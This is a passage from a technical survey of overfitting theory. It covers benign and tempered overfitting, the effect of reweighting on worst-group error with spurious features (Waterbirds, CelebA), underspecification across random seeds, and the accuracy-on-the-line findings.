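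The conditions are hard to meet together because the tail must contain many directions yet have little total variance. When data have infinitely many directions with fixed variances, few patterns of variance meet both conditions. For example, if the k-th variance is proportional to k^(−α) times the logarithm of k + 1 raised to the power −β, overfitting is benign only when α is exactly 1 and β is above 1. The conditions are much easier to meet when the number of directions is finite and can grow with the number of examples, n. Bartlett and colleagues start with variances that shrink exponentially and add a little independent noise, of equal variance, to every input. Overfitting noisy labels is then benign if the number of inputs grows faster than n and the total added variance is small relative to n but not exponentially small.

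The proof assumes a linear model whose input components along these directions are independent. Very wide neural networks can behave almost like linear models during training, but their features do not satisfy the independence assumption. Bartlett and colleagues therefore left the extension to deep networks as an open problem.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Experiments suggest that ordinary deep networks do not usually overfit benignly. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) sorts learning methods by how their expected test error changes as the training set grows.

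| Class | Limit in regression | Limit in classification with K classes | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Best achievable error | Best achievable error | Kernel regression with a ridge penalty; networks stopped early |
| Tempered | Finite, but above the best | Above the best, but below guessing | Copying the label of the nearest training example; networks trained until they fit every label |
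| Catastrophic | Infinite | 1 − 1/K, the error of guessing | Gaussian-kernel regression without a penalty; regression at the double-descent peak |

The classification covers any learning method, including those that do not fit every label, such as the benign examples in the table. Mallinar and colleagues use the word "overfitting" only for methods that fit every label.

Mallinar and colleagues depart from the linear theory mainly by keeping the number of input dimensions fixed while the dataset grows, as happens when someone collects more data for the same task. Many proofs of benign overfitting instead let the number of dimensions grow faster than the number of examples. In the junk example, with 10,000 junk directions and 100 examples, fitting the noise adds about 1% of σ² to the test error. With 5,000 examples, it adds about 100%, because there are only two junk directions per example.

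For kernel regression, Mallinar and colleagues derived the limiting test error from how quickly the variances of the kernel's infinitely many features shrink. If the i-th variance is i^(−α), with α above 1, the test error on noisy labels approaches α·σ², where σ² is the noise variance. Overfitting is then tempered and adds (α − 1)·σ². The Laplace kernel, which measures similarity by a negative exponential of distance, has α = (d + 1)/d for d-dimensional data, so fitting the noise adds about σ²/d, or 10% of the noise variance in ten dimensions. The Gaussian kernel uses squared distance, and its variances shrink faster than any power of i. Without a ridge penalty, its test error grows without limit. The derivation uses an approximate formula from statistical physics, but simulations closely matched its predictions.

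The evidence on neural networks is experimental. Zhang and colleagues had shown that test error rises with label noise at a fixed dataset size. Mallinar and colleagues then trained a large convolutional network to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, flipped a varying share of the training labels, and found that the extra error persisted as the training set grew. In their classification experiments generally, the extra error rose almost one-for-one with the share of flipped labels. Networks that told 0 from 1 in photographs of house numbers showed the same pattern when trained until they fitted every label. When training stopped at the best point, their error approached zero as the data grew, even at sizeable noise levels.

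In a simpler experiment, a small network was trained to output 1 for every input, using labels with added noise of variance 1. Its test error came close to the best possible early in training. Once its training error fell below the noise variance, it could reduce that error further only by fitting noise, and its test error rose and then levelled off. Fitting noise has increased test error in the experiments so far, but their datasets were of moderate size at most, so the results leave open whether much larger networks and datasets behave differently.

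### Classification tolerates more than regression

A two-class linear classifier only needs to predict the right sign, while a regression model has to predict the right number. *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues, 2020) showed that minimum-norm fits can succeed at both tasks, at classification only, or at neither.

The version of the example with a million junk directions falls in the middle group. The fit keeps only 9% of the signal, so in regression it misses most of the variation in the label. Suppose each training label is instead the sign of the signal, +1 or −1. The fit then gives the signal a weight of about 0.07. On a new input, the junk adds a random disturbance with a standard deviation of about 0.009, which is much smaller than the signal's typical contribution, so the prediction has the wrong sign in only about 4% of cases.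 If 10% of the training labels are wrong, the error rate rises to about 5%.

Muthukumar and colleagues measure survival, the share of the true signal that remains in the fit, and contamination, the size of the disturbance from all the other features. Regression works only if survival is close to one, while classification works if survival is large compared with contamination. Their model always has far more low-variance directions than examples, so fitted noise does little harm. When regression fails, it is because the signal shrinks. They proved that in some settings, classification error goes to zero as the dataset grows while regression does no better than always predicting zero.

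They also showed that this analysis applies to the usual ways of training a classifier. Gradient descent on the logistic loss leads to the max-margin classifier, the linear classifier that separates the training classes with the widest gap. With enough features, every training example lies on the edge of the gap, which makes the max-margin classifier identical to the minimum-norm fit. For Gaussian features of equal variance, more than 10·n·ln n + n − 1 features are enough for n training examples, with probability at least 1 − 2/n. For 100 examples, this means about 4,700 features and a probability of at least 98%. In experiments, fewer features were enough.

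This tolerance depends on having many more dimensions than examples. In experiments by Mallinar and colleagues, the classification error of neural networks rose almost as fast as the share of wrong labels, and typically faster than the error of kernel regressions.

Adding inputs can also affect regression and classification differently. In *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion*, Liu and Xia (2026) studied models that receive two related sets of inputs together, such as readings from two sensors. For regression, they identified conditions on the variances that guarantee benign overfitting. If each set meets these conditions separately, so does the combination, however the two are correlated. Outside these conditions, overfitting can be benign with each set alone but harmful with both. Classification has no such guarantee, because combining inputs can change survival and contamination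 in different directions. Overfitting that is benign with each set alone can become harmful when the sets are combined, and harmful overfitting can become benign. In one construction, overfitting was harmful for both tasks with either set alone, and combining the sets made it benign for classification but not for regression.

### Other norms and non-Gaussian data

Gradient descent leads to the minimum-norm solution, but other training algorithms can lead to other solutions. In some settings, Adam, which is widely used to train neural networks, finds the exact fit whose largest weight is as small as possible. For norms other than the sum of squares, almost all earlier analyses of benign overfitting required Gaussian inputs. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) extended the theory to other norms and to independent inputs that rarely take extreme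 values.

Their results cover the norms that add up the p-th powers of the absolute weights and take the p-th root. The usual case is p = 2, and p = ∞ gives the largest absolute weight. They proved that overfitting can be benign for every p above 1 and derived sufficient conditions for it. Suppose the signal occupies only a few directions and there are m junk directions, each with variance s². For p = 2, the conditions require the total junk variance m·s² to be much smaller than the number of training examples n, and n to be much smaller than m, which matches the result of Bartlett and colleagues. For example, 100 examples and 10,000 junk directions of variance 0.001 give m·s² = 10, n = 100 and m = 10,000.

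For p = ∞, the first quantity becomes m²·s², which is 100,000 in the same example, so the condition fails badly. Overfitting is harmful here, although failing a sufficient condition does not by itself prove that. This norm depends only on the largest weight, so using all 10,000 junk weights at full size gives the same norm as using one. The solution can then fit the labels with junk at such a small norm that, with a noise variance of 1, the signal keeps only about 5% of its weight. The same data can therefore make overfitting benign under one training algorithm and harmful under another.

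At p = 1, where the norm is the sum of absolute weights, the distribution of the inputs matters too. Earlier researchers had proved benign overfitting for this norm with Gaussian inputs. Barzilai and Shamir showed that it can fail when each input is either +c or −c with equal probability. The excess error is then at least proportional to σ²·log n, with a probability that does not shrink as the dataset size n grows, so more data can increase the error.

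### Stored noise and expressed noise

Directions and variances describe linear models, but decision trees and nearest-neighbour rules can also fit noisy labels exactly. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) compares all such learners by separating the noise a model stores from the noise that affects its predictions on new inputs.

Storage is the information a trained model contains about its training labels, beyond what the training inputs already reveal. An interpolating model fits every training label, so anyone who has the model and the inputs can recover all the labels, including the wrong ones. With n training examples, every such model therefore stores exactly n times the label noise per example, which is the uncertainty, in bits, about a label once its input is known. Because this amount is the same for good and bad interpolating models, storage can't be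 used to tell them apart.

Expression measures how much a prediction depends on which training sample the learner received. If a learner retrained many times on fresh samples always makes the same prediction for a new input, it expresses zero bits at that input. If its predictions are split equally between two classes, it expresses one bit. Expressed information is the average number of bits over new inputs.

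Nikolaou tested five learners on an artificial task with 4,096 training examples. One input feature determined the correct label, another 16 were irrelevant, and 15% of the labels were wrong on average. This amounted to 0.595 bits of noise per example, or about 2,437 bits in the training set. All five learners had a training error of about 0.001 rather than zero because a few examples had identical inputs but conflicting labels.

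| Learner | Expressed information (bits) | Excess test error |
|---|---|---|
| Memorise-and-smooth | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Random forest | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.406 | 0.064 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.642 | 0.125 |
| Full-depth decision tree | 0.660 | 0.131 |

The first learner, which Nikolaou built for the purpose, returns the memorised label for any training input. For any other input, it takes a majority vote among training examples with the same value of the informative feature. New inputs almost never match a training input, so the learner rarely returns a memorised mistake. A random forest similarly reduces the effect of noise by averaging many trees that each fit noise. The nearest-neighbour rule gives each new input the label of the closest training example, even when that label is wrong.

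For two classes, Nikolaou proved an exact relation between expression and excess error. At inputs where a learner's most common prediction is correct, it loses accuracy only when a particular training sample changes its prediction. It also makes mistakes where its most common prediction is wrong, even with zero expression. Overfitting is benign when expression and this second kind of error both vanish.

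The earlier results fit this account. For minimum-norm regression, a version of expressed information suited to numerical predictions equals the noise term that Bartlett and colleagues analysed. In double descent, expressed information peaks along with test error. For a random-features classifier trained on 512 examples with 20% label noise, expressed information was 0.26 bits with 64 features (excess error 0.034), 0.98 bits with 528 (0.33) and 0.57 bits with 4,096 (0.099). The largest model had a lower error than the 528-feature model, but a higher error than the smallest, which could not fit every label.

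#### Choosing a model without validation labels

Nikolaou used expression to choose between learners because estimating it needs no held-out labels. The procedure splits the training data in half, trains one copy of each learner on each half, and picks the learner whose two copies disagree least on unlabelled inputs. The main test had 225 cases, one for each combination of 15 datasets, three types of label noise and five random repetitions, and each case had six candidate learners. The table shows how much higher the chosen learner's test error on correct labels was than the best candidate's. Two-part cross-validation holds out half of the data at a time, and five-part cross-validation holds out a fifth.

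| Selection method | Average extra error (percentage points) | Cases with the best learner chosen | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels on a held-out 20% | 1.36 | 156 | 1.00 |
| Two-part cross-validation | 0.98 | 164 | 1.24 |
| Five-part cross-validation | 0.56 | 177 | 4.99 |
| Least disagreement between halves | 0.55 | 181 | 1.25 |

The method without labels matched five-fold cross-validation with a quarter of the computation. It beat the other two methods partly because their validation labels were also noisy. The two halves of the data must not overlap, because copies of the network trained on the same wrong labels tend to make the same mistakes. The datasets and networks were small, so the experiment does not show whether the method works for large deep networks.

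Choosing the learner with the lowest disagreement can also select a poor one. When Nikolaou added simpler learners that could not fit the training data, the extra error from this method rose to 7.5 points, compared with 2.0 for five-fold cross-validation. A learner that is too simple to learn the right rule may make the same wrong predictions whichever sample it is trained on, so its disagreement is low. Label noise that mostly runs in one direction causes a related problem, because every candidate can learn the same shifted boundary between the classes and agree on the same wrong answers. Validation on labels with the same bias would not reveal these errors either.

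These measures probably miss spurious features for the same reason, though this is an inference and none of these papers tests it. A correlation that appears in every training sample is not noise. If two networks were trained on separate halves of the waterbird photographs, most waterbirds in both halves would be on water. Both networks could learn to use the background and then disagree on very few new photographs. The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues would not reveal the problem either, because it compares a model with the best linear predictor for the same source of data, and that predictor will also use the background if doing so improves accuracy there. A model could therefore overfit benignly and still depend on a feature that does not predict the label in data from other sources.

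## Larger models with better average accuracy and worse minority accuracy, 2020

Studies of double descent and benign overfitting measure a model's average error on new data from the same source as the training data. In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues also measured error on each group separately. They trained models of many sizes on data with a known spurious feature and gave the rare groups extra weight in the training loss. As the models grew, average test error fell, but worst-group error rose. The models that did best on the worst group were too small to fit all the training labels.

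### Waterbirds, CelebA and the reweighted loss

The experiments used two datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto new backgrounds so that the type of bird correlates with the background, and its four groups are the combinations of bird and background. CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, in which hair color already correlated with gender. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the spurious feature is gender, as given in the dataset's labels. The smallest of the four groups is blond men, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, or 0.85%.

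Both datasets are still standard benchmarks. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) uses both, along with a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels. The paper also shows a limit of worst-group error, which is an average over one group. When the mix of bird species within the minority group changed, the worst-group accuracy of one method, PDE, fell by about 34.7%.

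Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all training examples, so the 56 waterbirds on land barely affect it. The usual remedy is reweighting, which multiplies each example's loss by 1/p, where p is the share of training examples in that example's group:

reweighted loss = average over all training examples of (1/p) · loss

Each waterbird on land gets a weight of 4,795/56, or about 86, and each blond man a weight of about 117, so that the four groups in each dataset have equal total weight. Reweighting requires a group label for every training example, but the trained model does not need one to make predictions.

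### Error at different model sizes

For CelebA, the researchers trained ResNet10, a ten-layer convolutional network, at widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they used random-features models with 1 to 10,000 features. The inputs to these models came from a fixed network already trained on ImageNet photographs, so only the classifier varied in size. The table gives worst-group test errors in per cent, including results from a simulation described below.

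| Dataset | Best small model, reweighted | Models that fit every label, reweighted | Any size, not reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6 | over 60 | over 50 |
| Waterbirds | 26.6 | 42.4 at best | about 44 |
| Simulated data | 28.5 | about 55 | over 48 |

The CelebA model with the lowest worst-group test error was the narrowest, with a width of 1, and it misclassified 12.4% of the training examples in its worst group. The best Waterbirds model by the same measure had 90 random features and a worst-group training error of 17.7%. Average test error, however, was lower in the large models.

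Without reweighting, worst-group error is high at every model size. The finding therefore concerns reweighted training, as Bombari and Mondelli specify when they cite it. On Waterbirds, the large reweighted models did little better on the worst group than models trained without reweighting, so the extra size mostly cancelled the benefit of reweighting.

Average error does not reveal the high error on the worst group. Among the models trained without weighting the examples, the lowest average test errors were 4.6% on CelebA, at width 96, and 4.2% on Waterbirds, with 6,000 random features. Both models fitted every training label. A researcher who chose models by average validation error would probably pick ones like these, which misclassify about half of the worst group.

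The large reweighted models classified every minority training image correctly but had their highest test error on the smallest groups, so they had in effect memorised those images. The small models' results show that some patterns in the images work for all four groups. A large model could use the same patterns and memorise only the images that can't be classified correctly from them, but training did not produce such a model. The researchers used simulated data to find out why.

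### A simulation with two controls

The simulation has 3,000 training points. Each has a label y and a spurious attribute a, both either +1 or −1, and the two agree for 90% of the points. Each point also has 200 input features. The first 100 are core features, each equal to y plus noise with variance 100. The other 100 are spurious, each equal to a plus noise with variance 1. Averaging the core features reduces their noise variance to 1, so the average has the wrong sign about 16% of the time. The sign of the spurious features' average almost always matches a.

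Random-features models trained on these data with the reweighted loss behaved like the image models. A small model had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, while large ones levelled off at about 55%. The large models did very well on the majority groups and badly on the minority groups. When the researchers replaced the spurious features with pure noise, a large model had the lowest worst-group error, so the spurious features caused the large models' higher error.

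They then varied the majority share of the data and the ratio of the core features' noise variance to that of the spurious features. The larger the majority share, the more the large models' worst-group error exceeded that of the small ones. With equal shares, large models did better on the worst group than any small model. The noise ratio was 100 in the main simulation, and a higher ratio means that the spurious features are relatively more informative. Large models did worse on the worst group than small ones only when this ratio was about 1 or more. Raising it had little effect on the small models. Average error fell as model size increased in every setting.

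Average error and minority error can move in opposite directions here. The spurious attribute agrees with the label nine times out of ten, so the predictor with the lowest possible average error follows it unless the core average points the other way by more than about 1.1. For a minority point, the core average is centred on only 1, so this predictor gets about 54% of minority points wrong. It gets only about 2% of majority points wrong, for an average error of 7%. A predictor that uses only the core features is wrong 16% of the time in every group. The first predictor would therefore score better than the second on any large enough validation set from this source.

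Weighting the groups equally in the loss changes which predictor is best. The spurious attribute then agrees with the label only half the time, so it carries no information about the label and the best predictor ignores it. Small models came closer to ignoring it than large ones.

### Why the weights stop mattering

Weighting the training loss helps a model that can't fit every label, because the weights influence which examples it gets wrong. A model that fits every label makes no training mistakes, and both the weighted and the unweighted loss can approach zero.

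Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs the weights and that number had no clear relation. Flipping 5% of the labels did not meaningfully change this result, because the network could fit the flipped labels too.

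Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) give the simplest explanation in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times. With the logistic loss, gradient descent leads to the max-margin classifier, which depends only on where the examples lie. Extra copies do not move the examples, so the classifier stays the same. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved that no choice of positive weights changes the classifier, as long as the classes are separable.

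The logistic loss explains why giving an example more weight has less effect as training continues. Let m be the example's margin, which is large when the model classifies it correctly and confidently. For large m, the loss is close to e^(−m). A weight of 86 changes this to 86·e^(−m), which equals e^(−(m − 4.45)), so it is equivalent to subtracting 4.45 from the margin. That matters when margins are around 5, but margins keep growing during training, so a fixed subtraction eventually becomes negligible.

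Wang and colleagues conclude that this type of loss causes the problem, and that weights can still affect large models. If the loss falls as 1/m instead, a weight of 86 acts like dividing the margin by 86, and its effect never disappears. They prove that gradient descent on such losses leads to a linear classifier that separates the training data perfectly but still depends on the weights. In experiments on CelebA and an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, these losses consistently gave higher test accuracy than the usual reweighted loss, by up to 9%.

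Reweighting also fails with the squared loss, but for a different reason. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) builds on the argument for why gradient descent finds the minimum-norm solution in linear regression. Weighting the examples does not change which exact fit to the training data gradient descent can reach, so weighted and unweighted training end at the same solution.

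The proof also allows weights that change during training, as in group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which keeps raising the weight of whichever groups currently have the highest loss. Zhai and colleagues extended the result to very wide networks and showed that a ridge penalty helps only if it is large enough to reduce training performance substantially.

### Stopping short of an exact fit

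Sagawa and colleagues had already shown in 2019 that worst-group error depends heavily on whether the network fits every training label. They compared ordinary training with group DRO, using a 50-layer network under three conditions. The table gives worst-group test errors in per cent.

| Condition | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
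| Standard training to an exact or near-exact fit | 40.0 | 23.1 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Strong ridge penalty | 78.7 | 15.4 | 62.2 | 13.3 |
| Stopped after one epoch | 93.3 | 14.0 | 75.0 | 11.7 |

On CelebA, group DRO made no difference until a strong penalty or early stopping prevented the network from fitting the training data exactly. On Waterbirds, it helped somewhat even with an exact fit. The same restrictions made ordinary training worse for the minority, because a network that cannot fit every example gets the lowest average loss by misclassifying the rare ones. Regularisation therefore reduces worst-group error only when combined with a loss that protects the rare groups. Across all twelve cases, average error stayed between 2.6% and 8.2%, while worst-group error ranged from 11.7% to 93.3%.

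In the 2020 experiments, a strong ridge penalty reduced the worst-group error of large reweighted models but raised their average error somewhat. It did not fully remove the effect of size, since a small model still had the lowest worst-group error on CelebA and the simulated data. Larger models did better on Waterbirds, and with an even stronger penalty they also did better on the simulated data.

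Researchers need validation data with group labels to tune these methods. The Waterbirds validation set is balanced in the same way as the test set. A set of 1,200 images with the training proportions would contain only about 14 waterbirds on land, too few to estimate the error on that group reliably.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) explain in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* why reweighting the loss helps early in training even though it does not change the end point. They trained a small network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With the ordinary loss, the network learned to separate the two common classes by step 40, the common classes from the rare ones by step 150, and the rare classes from each other only at step 183. With reweighting, it made balanced progress on all of them by step 70.

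In a simplified mathematical model, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to a singular value of the label matrix. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, the network learns to tell the common classes apart about √R times faster. Weighting each class by one over the square root of its frequency makes the speeds roughly equal. These results are about rare classes, so they apply to spurious features only by analogy.

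### Memorising the fewest points

Weighting the training examples does not change the max-margin classifier, so the features a large model uses depend on the data and the preference for small norms. Sagawa and colleagues proposed that this preference leads to the solution that memorises the fewest training points.

By a rough count, a model that relies on the core features in the simulation has to memorise about 480 of the 3,000 points, because noise makes it misjudge 16% of them. A model that relies on the spurious features has to memorise only the 300 minority points. If half of the points were in the minority, the second model would have to memorise 1,500 and the first still about 480, so relying on the core features would require less memorising. The same is true if the spurious features are as noisy as the core ones, because the second model then misjudges about 680 points. Both reversals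 agree with the direction of the controls, but the count is too crude to predict exactly where the switch happens.

To turn this into a theorem, the researchers used a simpler linear model. Each input has one core feature, one spurious feature and a very large number N of noise features. For each example, the squares of the noise features add up to about v, and the noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular. Like the junk directions in benign overfitting, these features let the model memorise an example with little direct harm to its other predictions. Raising one prediction by c in this way adds about c²/v to the squared norm of the weights.

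Suppose every training point needs a margin of at least 1, and the model gives a weight of 1 to one feature and 0 to the other. If it uses a noiseless spurious feature, the majority points already have a margin of 1. Each minority point has a margin of −1 and needs a correction of 2, which adds 4/v to the squared norm of the weights, or 1,200/v for 300 minority points. If the model uses a core feature with noise variance 1, half of all points fall short of the required margin, most by a small amount. The squared correction averages 0.5 over all points, which adds 1,500/v for 3,000 points, so the spurious feature gives the smaller norm. With 1,500 minority points, the spurious feature would add 6,000/v, and the core feature would give the smaller norm. Optimising the weight in each case lowers the totals without changing their order.

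Sagawa and colleagues proved two general bounds of this kind. Let n be the number of training points and n_min the number in the minority. When the core feature is noisy and the spurious one nearly noiseless,

smallest squared norm using only the spurious feature ≤ A + B · n_min/v

smallest squared norm using only the core feature ≥ C · n/v

where A, B and C are positive constants. The first bound grows with the number of minority points, because the spurious feature handles all the others. The second grows with the whole dataset, because the core feature misjudges a fixed fraction of every group. When minority points are rare enough, the spurious solution has the smaller norm.

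#### The theorem

A real solution can mix the two features, and Theorem 1 covers that case. It requires at least 100 minority points and at least 2,000 majority points for each minority point. The core feature must have a noise variance of at least 1, the spurious feature must be nearly noiseless, and v must not exceed an upper limit. If N is large enough, the max-margin classifier then has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 with high probability, which is worse than guessing.

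The proof shows that a solution based on the spurious feature fits the data with a small norm. The minimum-norm solution cannot have a larger norm, so it can memorise at most 1 in 200 majority points. A solution that used only the core feature would have to memorise far more of them. The minimum-norm solution must therefore put a large weight on the spurious feature, and that weight pushes new minority points to the wrong side of the decision boundary.

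The second half of the theorem covers a model that has no noise features and so cannot memorise anything. Its worst-group error is below 1/4 when it minimises the reweighted loss on a large enough dataset with 2,000 majority points per minority point, a core noise variance of 1 and a noiseless spurious feature. As the dataset grows, the model's weight on the spurious feature approaches zero.

A ratio of 2,000 to 1 is far more extreme than the simulation's 9 to 1, so the theorem proves that the effect can occur but does not show how common it is. The account also assumes that the core feature is noisier than the spurious one, and the researchers note that other mechanisms might produce the same result. For example, an accurate rule based on the core feature could require larger weights. This happens in Puli and colleagues' numerical example, where the core feature is never wrong, so there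 is nothing to memorise, but the trained model still relies on a spurious feature that is ten times as large. The number of memorised points therefore indicates the size of the norm only when the features have similar scales. In real photographs, groups can also differ in other ways, such as the amount of label noise. Later researchers have tested whether model size causes the effect.

### Removing data instead of reweighting it

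If the balance between majority and minority points determines which features a large model uses, removing majority points should change the result. Sagawa and colleagues tested this by subsampling. They randomly discarded examples from the larger groups until every group was the size of the smallest, then trained on the rest with the ordinary loss. This left 3.4% of the CelebA training set and 224 Waterbirds images.

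With subsampling, worst-group error fell as models grew on both image datasets and in the simulation. The table compares the two approaches' test errors on CelebA, in per cent.

| Model and training | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, all data, reweighted | 11.3 | 25.6 |
| Large network, subsampled data | 11.1 | 15.1 |

Reweighting and subsampling both balance the groups, and earlier work on imbalanced data had found reweighting at least as good as subsampling. Their effects are very different when a model fits every label. The model must still classify a majority example correctly even if its weight is small, and if the core features misclassify it, the model has to memorise it. Deleting the example removes that need. In the simulation, subsampling would leave 300 majority and 300 minority points. The core features would misclassify about 95 of these 600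 and the spurious features would misclassify 300, so using the core features now requires less memorisation. Byrd and Lipton had found a similar difference in their image classifiers, where removing examples from one class clearly changed the predictions but weighting did not. Later methods that retrain only a network's last layer also use small balanced datasets.

Subsampling lowers average accuracy. The large CelebA network trained on the balanced subset had an average error of 11.1%, compared with 4.6% for the best network trained on all the data without weighting the examples. Someone choosing by average validation accuracy would therefore pick the second network, although its worst-group error is over 50% and the first network's is 15.1%.

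## Equal validation scores, different behaviour: underspecification from 2020

In the CelebA experiments, the network that did better on blond men had a higher average error, so average accuracy ranked the models in the wrong order. Many models can also score equally on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere, which is called underspecification.

### Two rules with the same score

Suppose that in a two-class task, one rule predicts the label from a core feature and another predicts it from a spurious feature. The rules give the same answer wherever the features agree, so their scores can differ only because of examples where the features conflict. Suppose these make up 5% of the validation set. If the core feature always predicts the label correctly, the core rule scores 100% both overall and on the conflicting examples, while the spurious rule scores 95% overall and 0% on the conflicting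 examples.

The gap here can be at most five points, and it shrinks if the core feature is sometimes wrong too. Suppose each feature matches the label 97.4% of the time and their errors are independent. The features still conflict on about 5% of examples, but each is right on half of those, so both rules score 97.4%. If the classes are equally common, no other rule based on these two features does better, and a larger validation set would not break the tie. In a new source where the spurious feature is unrelated to the label, the rule that uses the core feature still scores 97.4%, while the rule that uses the spurious feature drops to 50%.

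### Retraining with a different random seed

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues looked for ties in validation score among models built for practical use. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with near-equal held-out performance from the same training data and model type.

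They contrast underspecification with a structural failure, in which the most accurate model for the training source has to use the spurious feature. One skin-cancer classifier, for example, relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have used information missing from the photograph, in which case ignoring the ink would reduce accuracy. In a structural failure, every well-trained model should have the same flaw, whereas under underspecification, models trained in the same way should differ from one another.

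D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model many times, usually changing only the random seed, which sets arbitrary details such as the starting weights. They checked that the resulting models had similar held-out scores, then compared them on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour.

#### Images

The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, all from the same version, which other researchers had pretrained on 300 million images. The BiT copies also differed in how the researchers drew the random starting weights. The stress tests were ImageNet photographs corrupted at the highest intensity and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between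 copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unchanged | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on unchanged ones, and would typically range from about 15% to 25%. Accuracy on unchanged images did not reliably predict which copies would do well on the corrupted ones. Accuracy varied much less on brightness changes and ObjectNet, but the copies still made different mistakes there. Two ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of ordinary ImageNet images from the same classes.

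#### Medical data

The medical imaging results are less clear-cut. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The difference was statistically significant, though the new camera supplied only 287 images. In two of the copies, the relationship between predicted risk and actual disease rates was nearly the same on the four familiar camera types but differed markedly on the new one.

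Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier seemed to vary in accuracy within particular skin types. The variation was hard to attribute to sampling noise in only one of the four types tested (p = 0.03). With four independent tests, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low about 11% of the time, so this is weak evidence.

D'Amour and colleagues got a clearer result with a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records. Blood tests follow hospital routines, so their timing can reflect how closely staff are watching a patient. The researchers trained 15 versions of the model, with five random seeds for each of three network designs, and all scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a 100-point scale. When they shifted the recorded times of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, scores fell and varied more between versions. The model did not need the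 time of day to perform well on ordinary held-out data, since a version trained without it did just as well.

#### Language

For language, the researchers trained BERT, a network with 340 million parameters, five times from scratch on the same text. They then fine-tuned each copy 20 times per task, giving 100 models for each task. In one task, the model had to decide which person a pronoun referred to, and all 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The researchers also measured how much a pronoun's gender affected whether a model linked it to a given occupation. They compared this effect with the share of workers in that occupation who are women, and the correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models. Accuracy was almost unrelated to the strength of a model's gender association (rank correlation 0.08).

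Another task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In the training data, when two sentences share many words, one often follows from the other, so a model can score well by counting shared words. The 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on ordinary test data, but their ranking there had a correlation of only 0.07 with their ranking on HANS, a test designed so that this shortcut fails. The correlation differed on other stress tests, and was about 0.4 for sentences with added spelling mistakes.

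### Shortcut learning

Networks that rely on the shortcut features Geirhos and colleagues described in 2020 also pass ordinary held-out tests, although their designers did not intend them to use those features. According to their paper, the rule a network learns depends on its architecture, its training data and how training adjusts its weights, because these make some rules easier to learn than others.

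D'Amour and colleagues agree, and add that the random seed alone can change which shortcut a model uses. If a model trained with one seed relies heavily on a shortcut and an equally accurate model trained with another seed barely uses it, the task does not require that shortcut. Designers could therefore add constraints that discourage it without losing held-out accuracy. In a structural failure, such as the one with the ink marks, discouraging the shortcut would reduce held-out accuracy.

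A network can also take a shortcut when the intended rule is easy to learn. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) showed this for linear classifiers trained by gradient descent. It traced the failure to two kinds of imbalance that a spurious correlation creates in the data, one geometric and one statistical.

### When validation accuracy does predict accuracy elsewhere

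Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that validation accuracy is often an excellent guide to accuracy on data from other sources. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour rules to large neural networks, and tested each on held-out data from its training source and on data from elsewhere. If models with equal validation scores often differed greatly, validation accuracy should be a poor guide to accuracy on the data from elsewhere.

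Accuracy usually fell on the new data, but by a predictable amount. The researchers plotted the two accuracies against each other on a probit scale, which stretches the range near 0% and 100%, and the models fell close to a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version of that test, the line explained 99.7% of the variation. For ImageNet and its newer version, it explained 99.6%. The pattern also held for 162 models trained on satellite images taken up to 2013 and tested on images from 2016 to 2018. The researchers scored each of these models only on the region where it did worst, and the line still explained 98.4% of the variation. Changing a model's size, regularisation, training time or number of training examples moved it along the line but rarely away from it.

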